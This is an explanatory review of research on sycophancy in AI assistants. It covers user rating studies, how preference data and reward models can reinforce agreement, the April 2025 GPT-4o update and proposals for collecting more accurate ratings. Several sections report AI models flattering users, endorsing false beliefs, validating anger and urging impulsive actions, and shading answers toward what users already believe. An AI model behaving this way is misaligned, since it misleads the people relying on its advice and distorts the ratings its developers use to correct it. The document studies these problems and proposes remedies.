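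Participants often explained their rankings in terms of effort. They wanted advice that was "short and sweet" and disliked styles that ended with questions. Step-by-step advice took about 12 seconds longer per claim than a plain statement of the key fact. If effort counts as discomfort, the most accurate style lost points because it was less comfortable to use.

The evidence for this reading is mixed, though. The plain statement was the quickest style and the easiest to use, but it ranked only in the middle. Third place also means little, because four styles, including the plain and step-by-step ones, ranked too closely to tell apart. Sabouri and colleagues say in one passage that the step-by-step style helped accuracy most, and in another that the plain statement did. Each style appeared with only five claims, which were the same for everyone, so some styles may have had easier claims. Since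 26 of the 40 claims were false, advice that simply made people more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

Unlike the users who rated assistants on policy or personal conflicts, these participants learned after every claim whether they had been right. They could have used this to work out which styles helped, but five claims give little evidence. Suppose one style leads to the right answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. After five claims with each, there is a 36% chance that the better style will have done no better than the other. A participant could therefore easily finish the experiment without seeing that a style worked, even though they would notice within seconds if it was tedious.

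### Could users already have the validation they want?

The results look contradictory until we compare what each study offered its users:

| Study | Task | What users compared or received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Endorsement or disapproval | Higher ratings for endorsement |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Affirming, neutral or challenging assistant | 54.6% chose the affirming one |
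| Rathje, Ye and colleagues | Polarized political issues | Chatbots including flattering and challenging ones | Users saw the flattering ones as less biased |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions | Objective, default or two sycophantic versions | Lowest ratings for objective, others similar |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | Default or more sycophantic assistant | Slightly higher ratings for default |
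| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Agreement with or without flattery | Agreement without flattery raised trust |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Checking facts | Eight styles of advice | The favorite was not the most accurate |

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. If so, people should object to less validation but gain nothing from more.

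Suppose, as a made-up example, that the owner is happiest when 65% of an assistant's arguments support her plan, and that her discomfort is the square of the distance from that figure in percentage points. At 40%, the distance is 25 points, so her discomfort is 625. It is 9 at 62%, the default in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and 144 at 77%, their more sycophantic version. Going from 40% to 62% would therefore reduce her discomfort by 616, while going on to 77% would increase it by only 135.

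The studies that found a preference for sycophancy compared it with less validation than users normally get. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, while the alternative disapproved of what they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI step to remove validating language from their neutral assistant's replies, because models tend to validate users even without being told to. Neither study compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison and found no preference for more sycophancy.

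Naveed and Fain's experiment is the best test because it compares the default version with both less and more sycophantic ones on the same task. Satisfaction rose by 0.64 points from the objective version to the default, then stayed level or dipped slightly with more sycophancy, as we would expect if users have a bliss point.

A ceiling on the ratings could also produce this result. The default assistant averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement. Its instructions may also have left little room for the sycophantic versions to be more validating. When a simulated user mentioned liking a piece of work, the default version gave warmer feedback in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, more often than either sycophantic version. People who talked to the sycophantic versions may therefore have received no extra validation of this kind. Conlon and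 Schwardmann's results are less open to the ceiling objection because their ratings averaged about 3.5 out of 5.

Alternatively, people may dislike criticism but not care much about validation. That would explain why the objective and disapproving assistants did badly, but not why people preferred the affirming assistant to a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed with them. Cheng and colleagues had trouble creating a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some users may therefore find it comforting enough if an assistant doesn't mention a fault.

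The bliss point probably also depends on the subject. People have little reason to feel hurt when an assistant questions how they would split $3, but they may want much more support after a fight with their sister. No study in the table tested whether people discussing a personal conflict would prefer more endorsement than ordinary models give. Average ratings can also obscure differences between people. If half of users wanted more validation and half wanted less, adding some would hardly change the average rating, although almost nobody would be at their bliss point.

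Some evidence from the market suggests that users don't always reward more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default assistant in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend from 2024 onward. If users always rewarded more of it, we might expect companies that train their models on user ratings to have supplied more. But this comparison, too, used economic decisions and looked only at the first reply, so it can't show how models respond to a user who is upset or keeps arguing.

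Users' preference for a certain level of validation explains most of the disagreement between the studies of sycophancy, but it does not mean that users get the accuracy they want. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default version was 22 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the objective one, but scored 0.64 points higher for satisfaction. Suppose users could see that whole accuracy gap and had no other information about how accurate the two versions were. In the rating formula, they would prefer the objective version if 0.22 × a were more than 0.64, so a would have to be above about 2.9. That is, they would have to rate an assistant that is always right about three points higher, on a five-point scale, than an equally pleasant one that is always wrong.

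That seems a small thing to ask of people who name truthfulness more often than anything else. The calculation is rough because it combines accuracy on one task with ratings from another, and users might care less about accuracy in a chat about plastics than in one about a lease. To find out what users would do, researchers would have to show them the correct answers and then ask for the ratings again.

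## What user ratings teach AI models, and how to collect better ones

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings, so if the café owner gives a reassuring answer a high rating, she may affect the answers other people get. If she rates it highly because she misses its errors, a company can help by making errors easier to see. If she knowingly prefers comfort, her ratings will favor it even when she sees the errors.

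### How ratings become behavior

A developer starts with a model trained to predict text on a huge collection of writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Ratings usually come next. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will pick. The first model then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

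This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters prefer the reassurance to the warning. A typical reward model would score the reassurance only about 0.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). But the developer trains the assistant to score as high as possible, so with enough training on this score alone, it would give the reassurance almost every time, although 45 raters preferred the warning. In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

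The reward model has no information about why people chose as they did. Suppose two raters each give three stars to a wrong answer that agrees with the user and two stars to a correct answer that disagrees. The first rater cares only about accuracy (a = 5) but thinks the wrong answer is 60% likely to be right and the correct one 40%. The second knows which answer is right, but her a is only 1, and she gets 3 points of comfort from the agreement and 1 from the correction. Their ratings are identical, and a reward model trained on either set would learn to score the agreeable answer higher.

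### What the early evidence showed

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic had used for training. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each of 15,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features, and was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen.

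Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. But GPT-4 judged truthfulness without an answer key, so it may have missed some of the same errors that the crowdworkers missed.

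A second experiment tested whether people can recognize a convincing falsehood. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they produced a reply that explained the user's mistake and a sycophantic reply that defended it. The sycophantic reply about the sun claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

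The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model favored flattery, because the bare corrections were unhelpful remarks like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

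Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had little reason to want the false answer, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that people miss errors than that people want agreement.

### How much of the problem comes from ratings?

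Later research found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

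The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
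| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Anthropic's crowdworkers favored agreement much more when the user had a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's users did the opposite. They were judging answers in their own conversations, so they may have had more reason to want agreement. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't show that this caused the difference.

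When most users in a dataset are right, ratings can reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn to agree with users who are wrong as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how many claims in a dataset are valid before training on it, and giving more weight to cases where the model should correct the user.

Much of the sycophancy may also be there before training on preferences begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. One of their three tests measured social sycophancy, which includes validating users too readily and accepting their framing of a situation:

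| Model | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The biggest increase in sycophancy came from the example answers. Across all three tests and models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. These models are small, however, and a company that trains on feedback from millions of users may get different results. Ratings could also have an indirect effect, since OpenAI says existing models write some of its example answers, and ratings may have shaped those models.

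Human ratings are not the only source of agreement. Developers also use AI models as graders, and a grader told to reward "supportiveness" may reward flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasized such values, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

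### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

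OpenAI's account does not give the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid answer comes out ahead by 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If the main signal has only 70%, the candid answer falls behind by 0.2 points, and further training will favor flattery.

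OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users approved of it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The user trial relied on measures of approval, such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to showing that approval was a misleading target.

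The episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode also can't show whether users who gave a thumbs-up wanted flattery or mistook it for good advice.

### An experiment to separate wanting from missing

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could separate these possibilities. They planned to have 800 American adults each answer 40 multiple-choice questions. For 30 of the questions, participants would then see an AI-generated answer, estimate how likely it was to be correct and rate it from 0 to 5 stars.

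Half the participants would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and half would learn it afterwards. The second group would rate the way people usually do, without first being told the correct answer. The first group couldn't mistake a wrong answer for a right one, so their ratings should show what they want.

The two raters who each gave the wrong answer three stars and the correct one two would now give different ratings:

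| | Wrong answer that agrees | Correct answer that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Either rater, before learning the truth | 3 | 2 |
| Rater who missed the error, after learning the truth | 0 | 5 |
| Rater who wants agreement, after learning the truth | 3 | 2 |

Correctness and agreement often go together, so the design varies both. When a participant answers correctly, the AI agrees 75% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. When a participant is wrong, the AI can repeat the mistake, give the correct answer or make a different mistake. The AI would repeat one group's mistakes 45% of the time and another's 25%, but it would correct both groups about equally often (44% and 47%). The researchers also planned to draw the AI's wording at random from ten templates, so that correct answers wouldn't sound systematically better than wrong ones.

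To encourage honest answers, the researchers planned to reward accurate beliefs and tie the ratings to the kind of assistant each person would like. Half the participants would answer questions on math and English usage, and the other half would answer questions on political and social facts about groups of Americans. At the end, all participants would predict their score on the last ten questions, to test whether an AI that agrees more leaves people with a worse sense of their own ability.

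Varying when people learn the truth would separate wanting agreement from the other explanations, but it wouldn't distinguish among the others. People who overrate an agreeable answer because they hope it is true, because they can't judge it, or because they treat agreement as evidence should all lower their rating once they know it is wrong. Their reported beliefs and the two kinds of question might help distinguish these explanations. But asking for those beliefs just before the rating could make people think harder about accuracy than they normally would, as it did when Pennycook and Rand's participants judged headlines.

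Caprini and colleagues registered a study that could answer the question and planned to collect the data in May 2026. As of early December, they do not appear to have published any results.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Even if raters didn't prefer agreement, a company could still gain from a sycophantic model. Cheng and Reshidi consider a company that wants its model to seem as reliable on a user's question as advertised. The user doesn't know whether it is, but can sometimes check an answer. If the model is less reliable than advertised, its answers tend to be further from the truth, so each check is likely to hurt its reputation.

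Suppose the user checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. The company can then avoid some checks by moving answers toward what the user already believes. This makes the answers less accurate, but a small move makes a check less likely and does little extra damage if the user does check.

Take the owner who expects 1,000 passers-by a day. The assistant's best estimate is 1,500, with a typical error of 300, so the squared error averages 90,000. In the simplest case of the model, where the advertised accuracy is almost perfect, the company wants to minimize the chance of a check times the average squared error that the check would reveal. If the owner's chance of checking rises from 20% for an answer of 1,000 to 70% for an answer of 1,500, the company does better by shading the estimate:

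| Estimate given | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (honest) | 70% | 90,000 | 63,000 |
| 1,400 | 60% | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,300 | 50% | 130,000 | 65,000 |

If she checked every answer 70% of the time, shading the estimate to 1,400 would raise the damage to 70,000, so the company would have no reason to do it. In the full model, checking at a constant rate leads the company to exaggerate somewhat, because a well-informed source tends to give bolder answers. The company shades its answers only if users check surprising ones sufficiently more often than others. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best strategy.

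This is a theory about incentives, and it doesn't show that any company designs its models this way. It assumes that the company sets its reporting policy in advance and that the user knows it. It also makes a testable prediction that sycophancy should disappear on a topic as the model's accuracy there approaches the advertised level. Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Çelebi and others, who found that models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits a theory in which sycophancy varies by topic, though models may simply know more about elementary mathematics.

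Uneven checking can also skew ratings even if the company isn't acting strategically. Suppose welcome and unwelcome answers are each wrong 20% of the time, and a rater checks 10% of the welcome ones and 60% of the unwelcome ones. She will find errors in 2% of the welcome answers and 12% of the unwelcome ones. If she gives a thumbs-down whenever she finds an error, the reward model will learn that unwelcome answers are six times as likely to be bad. This can happen even if she cares only about accuracy and every error she reports is real.

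### Does the conflict lie in the models too?

Raters might reward a kind tone without ever knowingly rewarding a wrong answer. This would be harmless if a model could become kinder without becoming less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether models stay accurate by default when trained to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

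The warmer models had higher error rates than the originals, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warmer models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

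Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. Warmth therefore seems to have changed how the models answered people more than what they could do. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

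None of this training used ratings. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing that kind people often avoid contradicting others. If so, raters who reward only a kind tone could still make a model less accurate. But the experiment used older models and one method of making them warmer, so it doesn't show that warmth and accuracy must conflict. A developer could reward both, or train on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

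Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy draw a similar distinction between numerical and verbal sycophancy. As LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy*, numerical sycophancy moves the answer toward what the user believes, while verbal sycophancy consists of flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone. Suppose the café owner expects to take in $400,000 a year and the evidence points to $300,000. An assistant that predicts $380,000 in a dry tone is numerically sycophantic, while one that praises her lavishly but predicts $300,000 is only verbally sycophantic.

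The MIT team is still testing how people's decisions change when it varies both kinds of sycophancy in an assistant's answers and, independently, how people interact with the assistant. Encouragement, for instance, might help an unsure user take in good advice but lead an overconfident one to trust the assistant too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also scored agreement and flattery separately, on nine-point scales, which makes it easier to see which one a model has too much of.

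### Ways to collect better ratings

#### Show the truth first

Developers could give raters the correct answer, or reliable evidence about it, before they rate. This should help if raters miss errors because they want an answer to be true, can't judge its accuracy, or trust it because it agrees with them. It won't stop raters from knowingly choosing comfort over accuracy, but it will let developers see when they do and decide whether to train on those ratings.

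The potential gain is large. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, then picked the reply with the highest score. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic when the Claude 2 preference model did the scoring, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always scored truthful replies higher. Human raters who know the truth may fall short of that ideal, especially if they resent being corrected, and the experiment by Caprini and colleagues should show by how much.

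The main difficulty in collecting informed ratings is that somebody has to know the truth. Checking a math answer is easy, but checking a medical answer that needs a specialist is expensive. Nobody can know in advance whether a particular café will succeed, although an expert could still check the rent calculation. If developers collect informed ratings only where answers are easy to verify, the assistant may learn to be accurate about math but still flatter users about their business plans.

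#### Compare answers side by side

A user who gives a thumbs-up usually sees only one answer and may not know what a better one would look like. Showing two answers would address this evaluability problem, much as seeing two dictionaries helped Hsee's students judge the number of entries. For example, the owner might not think about rent until she saw an answer that mentioned it.

But most preference data already comes from comparisons, and people still favored agreement in two of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. Side-by-side comparison also makes differences in tone obvious. To help people judge accuracy, the display would have to highlight the facts on which the answers disagree and the evidence for each. For the café, it could show that one answer assumes rent at 10% of sales and the other 25%, with a link to the lease.

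Comparing two answers with their differences highlighted would take raters more time per judgment, and users who came for quick advice may not want to read both. Whoever chooses which differences to highlight could also influence the ratings. Highlighting every factual disagreement, whichever answer it favors, would reduce that risk.

#### Score accuracy and tone separately

When raters score accuracy and tone separately, the developer decides openly how much comfort can make up for a mistake, whereas an overall rating leaves that decision to each rater. Suppose a flattering answer gets 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for tone, while a candid one gets 4 and 2. The flattering answer wins on a plain average, by 3.5 to 3, but the candid answer wins by 3.4 to 2.9 if accuracy counts for 70% of the score. The developer could also reject any answer that scores below 3 for accuracy.

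Asking specifically about truth is meant to help both with people who trade accuracy for comfort and with people who judge whether they like an answer when asked whether it is right. There is some evidence that it works. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the Claude 2 preference model picked less sycophantic answers. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also gives developers a reason to measure accuracy whenever they train for tone.

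Asking users to rate tone and accuracy separately won't keep the scores independent, though. People who like an answer tend to think better of its other qualities, and users in earlier experiments described flattering assistants as objective. It would be safer for users to score only the tone and for other people, with time and access to sources, to score the accuracy. That requires paying a second group of raters. The developer must also decide how much weight to give each score, and a company that profits when users come back may be tempted to give tone too much.

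#### Ask again after the outcome is known

The owner could rate the advice when she gets it and again after a year of trading. The second rating would help if she hadn't seen the error at first, or had expected the truth to feel worse than it did. It would also show whether she still prefers the reassurance after living with the consequences.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But collecting ratings later is not enough if users never learn that the advice was wrong. People in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues kept finding the sycophantic assistant more helpful, and the Claude users who had taken on false beliefs gave above-average ratings. A follow-up should therefore record what happened, such as the café's takings,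 as well as how the user feels.

Outcomes also depend on luck, so comparing two kinds of advice takes many of them. If one kind is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, a developer would need about 80 outcomes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Some outcomes would stay unknown, because a café owner who heeds a warning and gives up the premises never finds out how her café would have done there. Users who reply a year later may differ from those who don't, and tracking users for that long raises privacy concerns.

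The delay is also a problem for training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a rating that arrives after a year of trading may apply to a version that has since been replaced. Developers could start with ratings of advice that people can check within days, such as repair instructions or a recipe, and use outcomes that take longer to test whether the quick ratings predict anything useful.
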